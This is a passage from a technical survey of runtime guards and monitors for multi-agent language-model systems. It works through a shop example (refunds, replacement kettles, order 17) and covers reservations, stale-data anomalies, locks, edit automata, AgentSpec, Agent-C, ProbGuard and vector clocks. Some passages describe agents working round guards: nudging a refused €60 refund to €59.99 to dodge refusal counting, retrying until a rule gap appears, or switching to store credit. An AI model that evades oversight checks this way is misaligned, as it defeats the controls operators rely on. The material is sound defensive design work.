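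The orchestrator should save each reservation to disk before it sends the call, because a restart would erase any that exist only in memory. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2026) includes this in a guarded cycle for agents. A language model proposes an action, and a guard checks it against the official state, not the model's own summary. If the action passes, the system records it in one indivisible step. The system then carries out the outside effect under a durable intent record, an entry that survives a crash and shows what the system was about to do. If the version of the state changes between the check and the recording, the guard has to check again.

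Suppose the orchestrator restarts and finds an intent record for call 208 with no result. The crash may have come just before or just after the orchestrator sent the call, and the record looks the same in both cases. So the outcome is unknown, and the reservation stays. Nasiri and colleagues present these mechanisms as requirements for future implementations. Their proofs cover a much simpler setting, in which agents exchange secrets in pairs, and don't show that recovery works.

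They also require every outside effect to be either idempotent (doing it twice has the same result as doing it once) or reversible by a compensating action. A payment system can make refunds idempotent by accepting an identifier with each request. If it has already handled a request with that identifier, it returns the earlier result instead of paying again.

The shop should send the payment system the approval number as the identifier, since each approval covers only one refund. The call number works if the orchestrator resends call 208 itself. But if the refund agent mistakenly proposes the same refund again, the orchestrator gives the proposal a new number, 209, and the payment system would treat it as a new refund. The repeated proposal should never reach the payment system, because the gate will find that approval 31 already has a reservation.

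Compensation is less dependable. Even if the warehouse can recall a parcel, nobody can recall an email that the customer has read. *Atomix* (2026) points out that restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint restores its memory but doesn't undo an email or a booking. Afterwards, the refund agent's context may no longer contain the refund, so the agent may well propose it again. The gate must therefore keep its reservations when the agent's memory is restored.

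### When the cost is known only afterwards

A refund call includes its amount, so the gate can reserve that much. Reserving money to run the agents is harder. Providers charge for language models by the *token*, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes, and nobody knows how many tokens a model will write until it stops.

Ye and Tan (2026) conclude in *Agent Contracts* that a monitor can stop the next call after an agent has exceeded its budget, but can't prevent a single large call from exceeding it. They divide a total budget among the agents, hold back a reserve, typically 10–15%, and return any unused budget to a common pool. In 50 test runs with three agents and a total of 100,000 tokens, the budgets handed out never exceeded the total. In one run, however, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it, a larger overrun than a 15%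 reserve would have covered.

A safer method is to reserve the most tokens a call could use. The orchestrator can count the input before it sends the call, and most providers let it cap the length of the output. Suppose 70,000 of 100,000 tokens have been used, and two agents are each about to make a call with 5,000 tokens of input and at most 15,000 of output. The gate reserves 20,000 for one call and makes the other wait. If the first call uses only 6,000, the gate returns 14,000 and the second call can start. However, a tight cap may cut off a model in the middle of a tool call, while a generous one makes other agents wait for tokens that go unused.

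### Old information and reordered effects

Reservations cover the time after the gate's check. Data can also change before the check, while the model is writing its call, which can take seconds or minutes. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, gives the example of an agent that reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight booking. Meanwhile, the user moves the trip to 21 June. The agent still books the flight for 14 June, although no component has failed.

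Khan calls this *stale-generation*. An operation i reads a piece of shared data, generates its output and then writes its result. The anomaly occurs if an operation j by another agent changes the same data in between:

read time of i < write time of j < write time of i, where the value that i read differs from the value that j wrote

Khan also defines three other anomalies precisely:

- *Phantom-tool*: a tool disappears after an agent has planned to use it but before the call.
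- *Causal-cascade*: an agent's result survives although it depends on an earlier result that the system has undone.
- *Tool-effect reordering*: the effects of several calls happen in a different order from the one in which the agent issued them.

Khan used Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs, to prove that the detectors for stale-generation, phantom-tool and reordering flag a recorded history exactly when it fits the definition. The cascade detector can also raise false alarms, for instance about starting values that nobody logged. Further proofs show that three ways of controlling access to shared data prevent stale-generation, though one of them does so only if every operation writes something. The proofs assume that the underlying locks work correctly. They don't cover timeouts, repeated calls or partial failures, which are left to later engineering, so they don't settle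 the hard cases above.

The gate already catches some stale information. If the approval agent withdraws an approval while the refund agent is writing its call, the gate refuses the refund because it checks the current record. It won't catch a stale value that no rule mentions. If the customer corrects her address while the replacement agent is writing its call, the kettle will go to the old address unless the gate compares the address in the call with the current one.

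A simpler check would refuse any call if the order's record has changed since the agent read it. But Zheng and colleagues point out that such version checks also refuse calls after harmless changes, such as an update by an auditor. They contrast this with checking the facts that determine whether the action is still acceptable. Before sending a replacement, the shop should check the address and whether the order has been refunded, but ignore a new phone number.

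How often stale-generation occurs depends mostly on how the agents share data. Khan ran agents based on GPT-4o on three jobs, with 100 sessions each. The anomaly appeared in 1% of sessions when a planner and an executor worked strictly in turn, in 35% when three agents handled a support ticket, and in all sessions when two agents read the same document before either edited it. The design of the jobs largely determined these figures. Khan's detector found no cases in 600 recorded runs from a public collection of multi-agent failures, but few of those runs had agents that read and then changed shared data.

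A stale value doesn't always affect the outcome. When Khan gave agents the current value instead of the stale one, a reviewer reached a different decision in all 43 cases, an engineer resolving tickets did so in 18 of 33, and an editor writing its own text did so in none of 100.

Khan found tool-effect reordering in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. When a model issues several tool calls in one turn, LangGraph's ToolNode component starts them all at once. Khan's test had five steps, beginning with creating a database and ending with opening it to live traffic. GPT-4o-mini issued several calls together in all 30 runs, and the effects happened out of order in 22 of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued one call at a time, and its effects never happened out of order. Khan simulated the tools and their delays, so the test shows that the fault exists but doesn't measure how common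 it is. The fault is easy to miss because the results appeared in the conversation in the correct order.

In the shop, the refund agent might issue a refund and the notice about it in one turn. The mail system is faster, so the customer reads that she has her €60 back, and then the payment fails. The rule

G(*notify*(o) → O *refund*(o))

prevents this by requiring a confirmed refund before the notice. It is an exception to counting reservations as completed actions: an open reservation is enough to block a replacement but not to allow a notice. Running the calls one after another would also keep them in order, as it did in Khan's test, provided the orchestrator stops when one fails. The runtime in *Agentao* runs calls to the same tool instance one after another but may run independent tools in parallel. That wouldn't be enough here, because the refund and the notice use different tools, as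 do the refund and the replacement.

### What locks cost

Databases have used locks for decades, but *Position* (2026), which calls for more work on concurrency control in multi-agent systems, warns against copying database methods unchanged. A database transaction takes microseconds, while a language model may need minutes, and a lock held that long blocks the other agents. The main alternative, *optimistic control*, lets agents work freely and checks for conflicts at the end. An agent that loses a conflict has to start again, which wastes everything its model has generated.

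Measurements of this overhead differ. Lyu and Zhang (2026) report in *CoAgent* that on ten workloads with frequent conflicts, both methods lost nearly all the speed gained by running agents in parallel. Their own system, which tells an agent about a conflicting change and lets it repair its plan, was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one at a time, and correctness stayed within 5% of that baseline. Khan found much lower overhead for optimistic control, at most about 8% more tokens on one of the three jobs. Locking raised the cost of the support-ticket job by 62% with GPT-4o and by 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

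These results are compatible, because the extra work optimistic control creates depends on how often agents conflict. In a separate test with heavier contention, Khan found that each aborted operation required about one extra generation. Lyu and Zhang tested workloads where conflicts were common. Their approach makes sense for agents that edit code together, but a shop that must never pay twice shouldn't rely on an agent to notice and repair a conflict.

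The shop can avoid most of this overhead because its gate acts after the model finishes writing, so it doesn't have to hold a lock while the model works. It still has to choose what each lock covers and how long to hold it.

| Method | Delay | Forbidden pairs that get through |
|---|---|---|
| One global lock, held until the action ends | 401 ms per call, so about 2.5 calls per second for the whole shop | none |
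| One lock per order, held until the action ends | up to 401 ms for a second call on the same order, none for other orders | none on one order, but limits across orders need further locks |
| One global lock for the check, with reservations | 1 ms per call, so up to 1,000 checks per second | none |
| One lock per order for the check, with reservations | 1 ms for calls on the same order | none on one order, but limits across orders need further locks |
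| Detection afterwards | none | every pair whose actions overlap |

If the orchestrator holds the global lock until the action ends, a dropped connection to the payment system can also stop the whole shop, because the lock has to stay in place while the outcome is unknown. With a lock per order, only order 17 has to wait.

For a shop with three agents, the best choice is probably to combine reservations with a single global lock for the check. This covers the customer limit and any shared budget without further locks, and the agents are very unlikely to make 1,000 calls a second. A much larger shop would need separate locks for orders, customers and budgets.

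Detecting conflicts afterwards takes the least work if they are rare and people can easily undo their effects, as with edits to a draft. It works poorly for refunds. Even if overlaps were rare at first, a customer who found that using the form and the chat at the same time could get them both a refund and a kettle might do it again on purpose.

### Which of two competing calls should win

Under a reservation scheme, the first call to arrive wins, regardless of what the customer or the shop would prefer. The customer gets a refund and no kettle because the refund agent was 3 ms faster.

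*Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses priorities to coordinate a team of simulated robot arms. Each arm has its own language model and reports its next action, along with the objects and places it needs exclusively. A *digital twin*, a program that keeps a simplified copy of the workspace, compares the reports. If several arms need the same object or place, the twin keeps only the action with the highest priority. Bringing an object to its final destination takes priority over passing it on. If actions are still tied, the twin chooses the one that leaves the object closer to its destination, and it breaks any remaining tie using a fixed number assigned to each arm.

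In the simulations, the arms completed 64% of their tasks, compared with 58% and 70% for two methods in which the models negotiated in natural language. They sent about 43 bytes per task, while the negotiating models sent more than 3,000. Without the digital twin's conflict rules, the arms made about 30% more invalid attempts.

The shop can't adopt this design unchanged. The arms start moving while they report, and the digital twin then sends a stop order to those that lose a conflict. That may work for an arm that has moved a few centimetres, but a payment may have gone through before the stop order arrives. To save communication, the system lets arms skip some reports, and unreported actions bypass the conflict rules. The shop's gate must instead receive every call and decide whether to allow it before it runs.

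To use priorities, the gate could collect proposals for, say, 10 ms before reserving anything. If both calls for order 17 arrived in that time, it could choose between them by a fixed policy, such as preferring what the customer asked for on the returns form. The wait would add little to an action that takes 400 ms. But it helps only when the proposals arrive within those 10 ms, and the refund and replacement agents may well make theirs minutes apart. A higher-priority call comes too late if a payment has already started.

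Choosing a winner separately for each contested item can block more actions than necessary. Suppose the customer has one refund left today, and agents propose, from highest to lowest priority, refunding order 18, refunding order 17 and replacing order 17. The rule that Yang and colleagues use blocks the refund of order 17 because the refund of order 18 uses the customer's last one. It also blocks the replacement because the refund of order 17 has higher priority, even though that refund won't happen. Only the refund of order 18 goes ahead. If the gate instead goes through the proposals from highest to lowest priority and reserves the items each one needs when they are all still free, it permits both the refund of order 18 and the replacement.

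## Choosing what happens when a rule would be broken

The warehouse has confirmed that the replacement kettle for order 17 is on its way. The refund agent, working from the returns form and holding approval 31, now proposes to refund €60. The gate finds the order in the state "replaced" and blocks the call. The orchestrator must then choose what to do next, because the agent still needs a result and the customer an answer.

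### Six ways to handle the refund of order 17

The orchestrator could stop the run. This requires no judgement about what the agent should do instead, and it makes sense if the agent seems to be under an attacker's control, because its next call may be just as bad. But the customer gets no reply, and work is left half finished. For example, if the orchestrator stops an agent after it issues a refund but before it sends the notice, the customer isn't told about the refund. With three agents, someone also has to decide what "the run" includes. If the orchestrator stops only the refund agent, the others can still act on order 17, but stopping all three interrupts other customers' cases. Payments already under way will continue, so their reservations must stay in place.

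The gate could refuse only this call and return the reason as the call's result: "Refused. Order 17 has already had a replacement. You can pass the case to staff." The agent can then explain this to the customer. The reason should make clear whether the obstacle is temporary. An open reservation may be gone in half a second, after which the same call would be allowed, but under the shop's whole-run rule a completed replacement blocks the refund permanently. A reason can also show the agent a way around the rule. For example, the agent might issue €60 of store credit instead, which the gate will stop only if the rule covers store credit.

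After a refusal, the agent may keep proposing the same refund. Each attempt uses another model call and changes nothing else, so the loop can continue until someone notices the cost. The orchestrator should count refusals for each tool and customer order, not by the exact text of the call. Otherwise an agent that tries €60, then €59.99, then €59.98 will never reach the limit. After a second refusal with no relevant change in the record, the orchestrator should pass the case to a person. Giving the agent a clearer reason for the refusal won't always help, because several rules can together forbid every call it has left. Tests of the rules should check for this fault.

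A third option is to run a safe action in place of the refund, such as opening a ticket for staff and telling the customer that someone will look at her case. Whoever writes the rule has to choose this action in advance, and it's easy to choose badly. For example, a reasonable-sounding promise to refund her if she sends the new kettle back would commit the shop to a refund that its own rule forbids. The substitute has to pass the gate like any other call, and the orchestrator has to tell the agent which action ran. If it returns only "success", the refund agent will tell the customer that her money is coming.

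Holding the refund for a person to review suits this case because a manager can find out whether the new kettle got lost in the post. The person must be a member of staff, since the customer would confirm her own refund. Staff who see a hundred requests a day may start approving them without reading them. The record may also change during the wait, so the gate has to check the other rules again before it releases the call. If the approval agent has withdrawn approval 31 overnight, the gate should not release the refund, even if the manager approves it in the morning.

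The orchestrator could also discard the call and have the agent generate another one. This works when an acceptable call is close to the rejected one, such as when the agent writes €66 instead of €60. For order 17, no amount is acceptable, so the agent has to choose a different tool. Repeated attempts take time and use tokens, and an agent that keeps trying until something passes may find a gap in the rules.

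Finally, the orchestrator could undo the earlier action by recalling the kettle. That would allow the refund under the cancellation reading, but not under the whole-run reading that the shop chose. Undoing is more useful after a violation has happened, but it can also fail, leaving the customer with both the kettle and the refund.

For order 17, the shop should refuse the call, tell the agent why, and bring in a person if the agent tries again. That takes a few minutes of staff time, and no money moves in the meantime.

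### What a monitor can enforce in theory

Schneider showed that monitors that can only halt a run can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor's decision depends only on the steps so far, so if it halts one run after step i, it also halts every other run that begins with the same i steps. Each run it rejects therefore has a point after which no continuation is acceptable, which is the definition of a safety property.

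A monitor that can only halt the run cannot enforce the rule "notify after refund", G(*refund* → F *notify*). If it halts the run just after a refund, the customer never gets a notice, but if it lets the run continue, the notice may still never come. It could halt before every refund, but that would also block refunds that the agent would have followed with a notice.

Adding a 24-hour deadline makes the rule a safety property, but a monitor that can only halt the agent still can't enforce it. Such a monitor can enforce a safety property only if it can prevent the step that would break it. Here, that step is the deadline passing, which happens even if the monitor halts the agent at hour 23.

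Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker gave monitors more power in *Edit Automata* (2005). (This is a different Bauer from the one who worked on LTL monitors.) An edit automaton sits between a program and the outside world. It reads each action that the program attempts and can let it through, suppress it, or insert other actions. Enforcement has to meet two conditions:

- Soundness: the actions that reach the world always satisfy the rule.
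- Transparency: if the attempted run already satisfies the rule, the monitor doesn't change its meaning.

Without the second condition, a gate that refused everything would count as perfect. The six responses to the refund of order 17 need different powers:

| Response | Power it needs |
|---|---|
| Stop the run | halt |
| Refuse and explain | suppress |
| Have the agent generate another call | suppress, perhaps many times |
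| Run a safe action instead | suppress and insert |
| Hold for a person | suppress, then insert the same call if the person agrees |
| Undo an earlier action | insert a recall, although the earlier action stays in the trace |

In later work, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed that edit automata can enforce, apart from some corner cases, the *infinite renewal* properties. Let P be the set of acceptable runs, including finite ones, which count as if they ended there. P is an infinite renewal property if, for every infinite run σ,

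σ ∈ P ⇔ σ[..i] ∈ P for infinitely many i

A good run may pass through bad states as long as it keeps returning to a good one. Every safety property fits this definition, and so does "notify after refund" for a single order. A refund puts the order in a bad state, and a notice returns it to a good one. If the last refund never gets a notice, the run stops returning to a good state.

An edit automaton could enforce the notice rule by suppressing the refund until the agent also proposes the notice, then releasing both. This suits tool-using agents poorly, because the refund agent normally waits for the refund's result before it writes the notice. Inserting the notice is more practical. If none has gone out by hour 23, the orchestrator sends the standard template itself. The theory assumes that an inserted action always works, but a mail server can be down, so the orchestrator should start early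 enough to retry.

The shop should apply this rule to each order separately. In a busy shop, the combined trace of all orders may never reach a moment when no notice is outstanding, even if every customer eventually gets one. The combined rule is then not an infinite renewal property, and a monitor that held back all refunds until no notice was outstanding could hold them forever.

### Rules that name their own response

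AgentSpec, the rule language that Wang and colleagues developed, lets the author of each rule choose the response. A rule's trigger can be an action the agent is about to take, a change in its environment, or its attempt to finish the task. If every condition in the check is then true, the system applies one or more of four responses:

- stop ends the task.
- user_inspection asks a person whether to continue.
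- invoke_action runs an action that the rule's author has chosen.
- llm_self_examine tells the model about the violation and has it plan a different action.

Under the formal definition, the whole task ends if the person rejects the call. A manager who turned down the refund for order 17 would also stop the refund agent from explaining the decision to the customer.

The finish trigger lets the shop insert a missing notice:

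```
rule @notify_before_finish
trigger agent_finish
check
  refund_without_notice
enforce
  invoke_action(send_refund_notice)
end
```

The shop's programmers would have to write the function refund_without_notice, and the shop would still need its timer for agents that never finish.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec in three settings, including a simulated household robot and a driving system. The robot was given hazardous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of the instructions in a category. With rules, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The driving system obeyed the traffic rules in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken them or got stuck.

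The third setting was an agent that writes and runs code, which received 750 risky instructions. The published counts add up to 422 programs that the agent tried to run, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). The paper claims more than 90%, which fits if one leaves out two categories. The rules flagged none of the 58 programs in those categories because the programs didn't contain the flaw that the instructions had asked for.

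The researchers also acted as the user and inspected the flagged programs. They judged 58 of the 333 harmless and let them run. If the rules had used stop instead of user_inspection, those 58 would have been false blocks. This is a good reason to involve a person when a rule relies on signs of danger, such as a command that lists system files. The shop's ban relies on confirmed events, so it should cause fewer false blocks.

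Checking a rule took less than 3 milliseconds on average, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for an agent's whole task. This doesn't include the time a person or a model needs to respond.

Rules written by a language model were less reliable. The rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote for the robot had 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall, so they missed about 29% of the hazardous cases. One of them banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. For the driving system, o1's rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios. Its rule against collisions identified the danger but responded poorly, stopping the car abruptly for any obstacle within five metres, whereas the handwritten rule adjusted the distances for following, yielding and overtaking.

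### Regenerating a call until it complies

Agent-C, the system built by Kamath and colleagues, makes the agent generate another call. It works in four steps:

1. The language model writes a tool call, and the system extracts the tool's name and arguments.
2. The system looks up any current facts that the rules mention, such as who owns an order.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace and asks an SMT solver whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules.
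4. If one could, the tool runs. Otherwise the system discards the call and has the model generate another, up to a fixed number of attempts.

The trace for order 17 contains a replacement, and the ban allows no refund after a replacement. The solver will find a contradiction for any refund amount the model tries, so only a call to a different tool can pass.

How the system retries depends on the model. With an open-weight model, whose internal probabilities are accessible, it can go back to the start of the tool name or argument and regenerate only that part. Commercial providers don't expose all these probabilities, so the system has to resend the whole prompt. In a comparison using the small open model Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, going back raised task success from 36.5% to 42.1% and cut the discarded text from about 257 tokens per model call to 18.

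Resending the prompt can produce the same refused call. The published algorithm for commercial models doesn't change the prompt between attempts, and the researchers ran Claude at temperature 0, the setting with the least random variation. When the attempts run out, Agent-C adds an error message with possible reasons for the refusal to the model's input, which can lead the model to try something else. But the algorithm doesn't limit how many steps in a row may end with such an error, so the shop would still need to count the refusals for each order itself.

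Agent-C only partly handles "notify after refund", because it detects a missing notice but doesn't send it. The solver accepts the refund, since a notice can still follow. When the model tries to end the conversation, the system adds an end marker to the trace and runs the solver again. If the notice is missing, no continuation can repair the trace, and the run ends in an error state. The orchestrator could respond to the error by sending the notice itself.

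Kamath and colleagues tested the system on 165 ordinary tasks from τ-bench and 34 adversarial ones that they wrote, in which a simulated customer asks for something the policy forbids. Over all 199 tasks, conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. On the ordinary tasks, the results were as follows:

| Model and tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with Agent-C | Task success without Agent-C | Task success with Agent-C |
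|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The adversarial tasks lowered the averages considerably. Without Agent-C, Claude conformed in 23.5% of the retail tasks in this group and completed the harmful request in 29.4%. With Agent-C, neither model completed any harmful requests.

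The rise in task success depends partly on how the researchers define success. A run counts as a success only if the agent completes the task without breaking a rule, so an unguarded agent that breaks one to complete the task scores zero. Some of the differences are also small, such as Claude's gain of 1.5 percentage points on airline tasks, which is about the same as the reported uncertainty.

The 100% figure measures conformance only to the written rules. If the shop forgot to write a rule against refunding a replaced order, Agent-C could still score 100% while customers received both a refund and a replacement kettle. Both models date from 2025, so the unguarded figures don't show how often current models break such rules.

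The researchers also compared Agent-C with other guards, using open-weight models. On retail tasks with Qwen3-32B, task success was 53% with Agent-C, 37% with AgentSpec, 26% with no guard and 10% with DynaGuard. On airline tasks with the same model, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C (39% against 36%). All three guards returned an error message when they blocked a call, but only Agent-C first tried to generate a compliant call. That may explain part of its advantage on the retail tasks, although the three also differ in the rules they can express. Agent-C also made the model slower, with an ordinary task taking 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 without a guard.

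Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the tools' state during a check. This holds when one agent works alone on a benchmark, but not in a shop with three agents, where the orchestrator would still need reservations.

### Intervening before the violation

For some rules, the last step before a violation is too late to act. A car 0.3 seconds from a collision may no longer be able to stop. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that estimates how likely a run is to stay safe and intervenes when the estimate falls below a threshold θ.

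The monitor reduces each moment of a run to a few yes-or-no facts, which together form a state. It then learns from recorded runs how often one state follows another. If n_ij is the number of recorded steps from state i to state j, n_i the number of all steps from i, and k_i the number of states that can follow i, the estimated probability of moving from i to j is

(n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i)

Adding 1 to each count prevents a possible step from getting probability zero just because nobody has recorded it. A model checker uses these numbers to calculate the probability that the run never reaches an unsafe state.

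Suppose the shop has records of 40 orders that had a refund while a second case was still open. In 12 of them the replacement agent then proposed a new item, and in 28 the second case closed without incident. The estimated probability of a forbidden proposal is 13/42, or 31%, so the probability of a safe ending is 69%. A monitor with θ = 0.7 would intervene, while one with θ = 0.5 wouldn't. If the monitor stopped every such run, about two thirds of the stops would be unnecessary. It could instead merge the two cases and tell both agents, which does little harm if the prediction is wrong.

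In *ProbGuard*, the researchers compared stopping with a warning in the prompt on simulated household tasks, using an agent based on GPT-4o-mini:

| Response | θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warn and let the agent plan again | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

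At the strictest threshold, stopping prevented nearly all unsafe runs but also nearly all useful work. The warning preserved most of the work, but one run in seven was still unsafe because the agent could ignore it. A warning like this can therefore only supplement a gate.

In tests on a driving system that doesn't use a language model, earlier warnings came with more false alarms. At θ = 0.3 the monitor raised no false alarms on safe runs, but it gave only 0.34 seconds' notice in one collision scenario. At θ = 0.5 the false-alarm rate was 75%. At θ = 0.7 the notice grew to almost 24 seconds, but the monitor raised an alarm on every safe run. A driver or staff member would soon learn to ignore a monitor that raised so many false alarms.

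The estimates are also uncertain. The researchers learned each model from 30 runs, although by their own analysis a formal guarantee would take at least 185 for driving and 530 for the household tasks. The method assumes the future depends only on the current state, so it ignores any relevant history that the state leaves out. If the shop's state didn't record whether a customer had a second case open, the monitor would give the same estimate whether the customer had one case or two. The counts come from past behaviour and don't update while the monitor runs, so the shop would have to collect new runs after changing the model behind an agent.

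The shop doesn't need predictions to enforce its ban, because the gate can block the second action at the last moment. Predictions could help with the 24-hour deadline for notices. If agents usually forget the notice when a case passes to another agent, the orchestrator can remind them straight away, and an unneeded reminder does almost no harm.

### Checking and repairing messages between agents

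Agents can also break rules in the messages they send each other. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) puts a proxy between two negotiating agents to check every message before delivery. If a message breaks a firm rule, for instance by referring to a deadline that has passed, the proxy returns it to the sender with an error. If a message only looks like a mistake, such as an offer that is worse for the sender than its previous one, the proxy adds a note and delivers it. This distinction is sensible because a worse offer may be a deliberate concession.

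In the test, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good twice as highly as the second, and the other had the opposite preference. If each took all of the good it preferred, their combined value was 400. An even split gave 300, or 75% of the maximum. The researchers ran 30 negotiations per condition with each of two Llama models. In the conditions below, the agents had to use a fixed message format, with or without the proxy.

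| Model | Average share of the maximum, without → with proxy | Standard deviation, without → with proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% → 78.2% | 15.2 → 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 83.5% → 82.8% | 6.6 → 5.8 points |

The proxy made the smaller model's results noticeably more consistent, but it hardly changed the averages. The fixed format was enough for the agents to reach agreement every time without the proxy. Albayaydh and Zhao didn't measure how much delay the proxy adds.

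The shop could use such a check when agents hand cases to each other. If the replacement agent writes that order 17 has had no replacement, the orchestrator can compare this with the record and return the message if the two disagree. It shouldn't silently correct the message, because the sender and receiver would then be working from different versions of the facts. The check works only for claims in fields that the orchestrator can read. If the refund agent adds a comment that the customer has promised to send the new kettle back, the proxy will deliver it whether or not this is true.

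## Checking agents that share no single log

The shop's gate can compare refunds with replacements because every call reaches the same orchestrator, which records them all in one order. Suppose the warehouse company starts running the replacement agent on its own servers. The refund and approval agents stay with the shop, but on separate machines. Each machine keeps its own log. The agents still exchange messages, but these take time to arrive, and no component receives every call.

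### Why "before" may have no single answer

An auditor could merge the three logs and sort them by time, but the machines' clocks differ slightly. If the warehouse's clock is 50 ms slow and a message takes 5 ms, the merged log shows the warehouse receiving the message 45 ms before the shop sent it. To prevent this, the difference between any two clocks must, roughly, stay below the shortest time a message can take (Lamport, 1978, *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*).

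Even perfect clocks don't show whether one agent could have known about another's action. If the replacement agent dispatches a kettle one millisecond after the refund agent pays, the timestamps put the refund first, but word of the refund could not have reached the replacement agent in time.

"Before" is also ambiguous when it relates two messages. Ferrando, Winikoff and colleagues (2019), in *On the Enactability of Agent Interaction Protocols*, give the example of Alice, who has booked Bob's apartment through a website and then finds a better one at Carol's. The website requires her to cancel the old booking before making the new one. She sends the cancellation, then the new request. Carol gets the request before Bob gets the cancellation, and the website charges Alice for a night at Bob's. "Message 1 comes before message 2" can mean any of the following:

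| Reading | Alice's case |
|---|---|
| Message 1 arrives before anyone sends message 2 | broken |
| Someone sends message 1 before anyone sends message 2 | kept |
| Message 1 arrives before message 2 arrives | broken |
| Someone sends message 1 before message 2 arrives | kept |

The shop's approval rule needs the first and strictest reading. The refund agent must receive the approval before it sends the payment request, so it isn't enough for the approval agent to have sent its message first.

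Message order also depends on the network. If all messages pass through one shared queue, they arrive in the order the agents sent them, so Alice's problem doesn't arise. Causal delivery is a weaker guarantee. If one message could have influenced a later one and both go to the same recipient, the earlier one arrives first. This wouldn't have helped Alice, whose messages went to two different people.

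### Causal order and vector clocks

Lamport defined an order that needs no clocks at all. Event a happened before event b in any of these cases:

- The same agent did both, and a came first.
- a is the sending of a message, and b is its receipt.
- A chain of such steps leads from a to b.

This relation is the *causal order*. Two events are *concurrent* if neither happened before the other, so neither can have influenced the other. An agent's causal past at a given moment contains its own steps so far and everything that happened before them.

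A *vector clock*, which Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern described in the late 1980s, lets each agent track this order. Each agent stores a list of counters, one per agent, all starting at zero. It adds 1 to its own counter at each of its events and attaches the whole list to every message it sends. When it receives a message, it first sets each counter to the larger of its current value and the value in the message, then adds 1 to its own counter.

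Here are three agents working on order 17. The counters belong to the approval, refund and replacement agents, in that order.

| Event | What happens | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The approval agent approves the refund | (1, 0, 0) |
| A2 | It sends the approval to the refund agent | (2, 0, 0) |
| R1 | The refund agent receives the approval | (2, 1, 0) |
| A3 | The approval agent withdraws its approval | (3, 0, 0) |
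| P1 | The replacement agent dispatches a new kettle | (0, 0, 1) |
| R2 | The refund agent pays €60 | (2, 2, 0) |
| R3 | It tells the replacement agent about the refund | (2, 3, 0) |
| P2 | The replacement agent receives this message | (2, 3, 2) |

One event happened before another exactly when none of its counters is larger than the other's matching counter and the two clocks differ. A1 happened before R2 because no counter in (1, 0, 0) is larger than its match in (2, 2, 0). But A3 and R2 are concurrent because A3 has the larger first counter and R2 has the larger second. The refund agent paid under an approval that was still valid according to the information that had reached it.

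R2 and P1 are also concurrent, and together they break the ban on refunding and replacing the same order. Neither agent could have prevented this by checking its causal past, because neither past contained the other's action. Agents can therefore enforce "refund only under an approval you know of" using what they already know, but to enforce "never both" they have to communicate before they act.

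Lamport clocks keep a single counter per agent, and the count increases along every causal chain. They give all agents the same complete order, but they can't show which events are concurrent. In the example, P1 would get 1 and R2 would get 4, as if the kettle had gone out first.

All these methods miss information that travels outside the system. In Lamport's example, a person enters a request on one computer and then phones a friend, who enters a second request on another. The system may place the second request first. The same can happen when the customer with the cracked kettle fills in the form and writes to the chat an hour later, because no message between the agents connects the two. Lamport suggests letting the person carry the information about the order. In the shop, the form could give her a case number for the chat to ask for.

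### Deciding on what an agent can know

Bollig's Causal Past Logic (CPL) applies this order to decisions by agents. In his example, a TestRunner tests a patch, a Security agent scans it, and a Committer decides whether to merge it. An Orchestrator hands out the work, but it doesn't hold a log of everything. The Committer may merge only if the latest results it can know of are good and both concern the version now proposed. The guard, the condition that it checks before merging, is:

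```
  @TestRunner.candidate = candidate
∧ @Security.candidate = candidate
∧ @TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed)
∧ @Security((status ≠ critical ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = cleared)
```

For an agent A, the new operator @A(φ) tests φ at the latest event of A in the causal past of the current event. @A.x gives the value of the variable x at that event. The plain *candidate* on the right of the first two lines is the version in the Committer's own memory. The operators S and Y keep their usual meanings but follow one agent's history, so the third line applies to the TestRunner's history, not the Committer's.

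The condition *status* ≠ pending is easy to overlook, but without it the Committer could merge a version that nobody had tested. Whenever the TestRunner starts on a new version, it changes *candidate* to that version and *status* to pending in a single event. Suppose version 1 passed and the TestRunner has just started on version 2. The first line would hold, and the old pass would still satisfy the third line because nothing has failed since then.

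If the Committer has never heard from the Security agent, directly or through others, there is no latest Security event at which to evaluate φ, so @Security(φ) is false and the merge is correctly blocked. But a negated guard such as ¬@Security(*status* = critical), meaning "no known critical issue", would be true before any scan had begun, and would allow the merge. Safety conditions in CPL should therefore require a positive report, because the absence of a reported problem may only mean that no report has arrived.

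### What travels with each message

Each message between agents carries a vector clock and two tables, rather than the sender's log. The first table holds the truth value of every part of every guard at each agent's latest known event. The second holds the values of variables that guards read from other agents, in this case only *candidate*.

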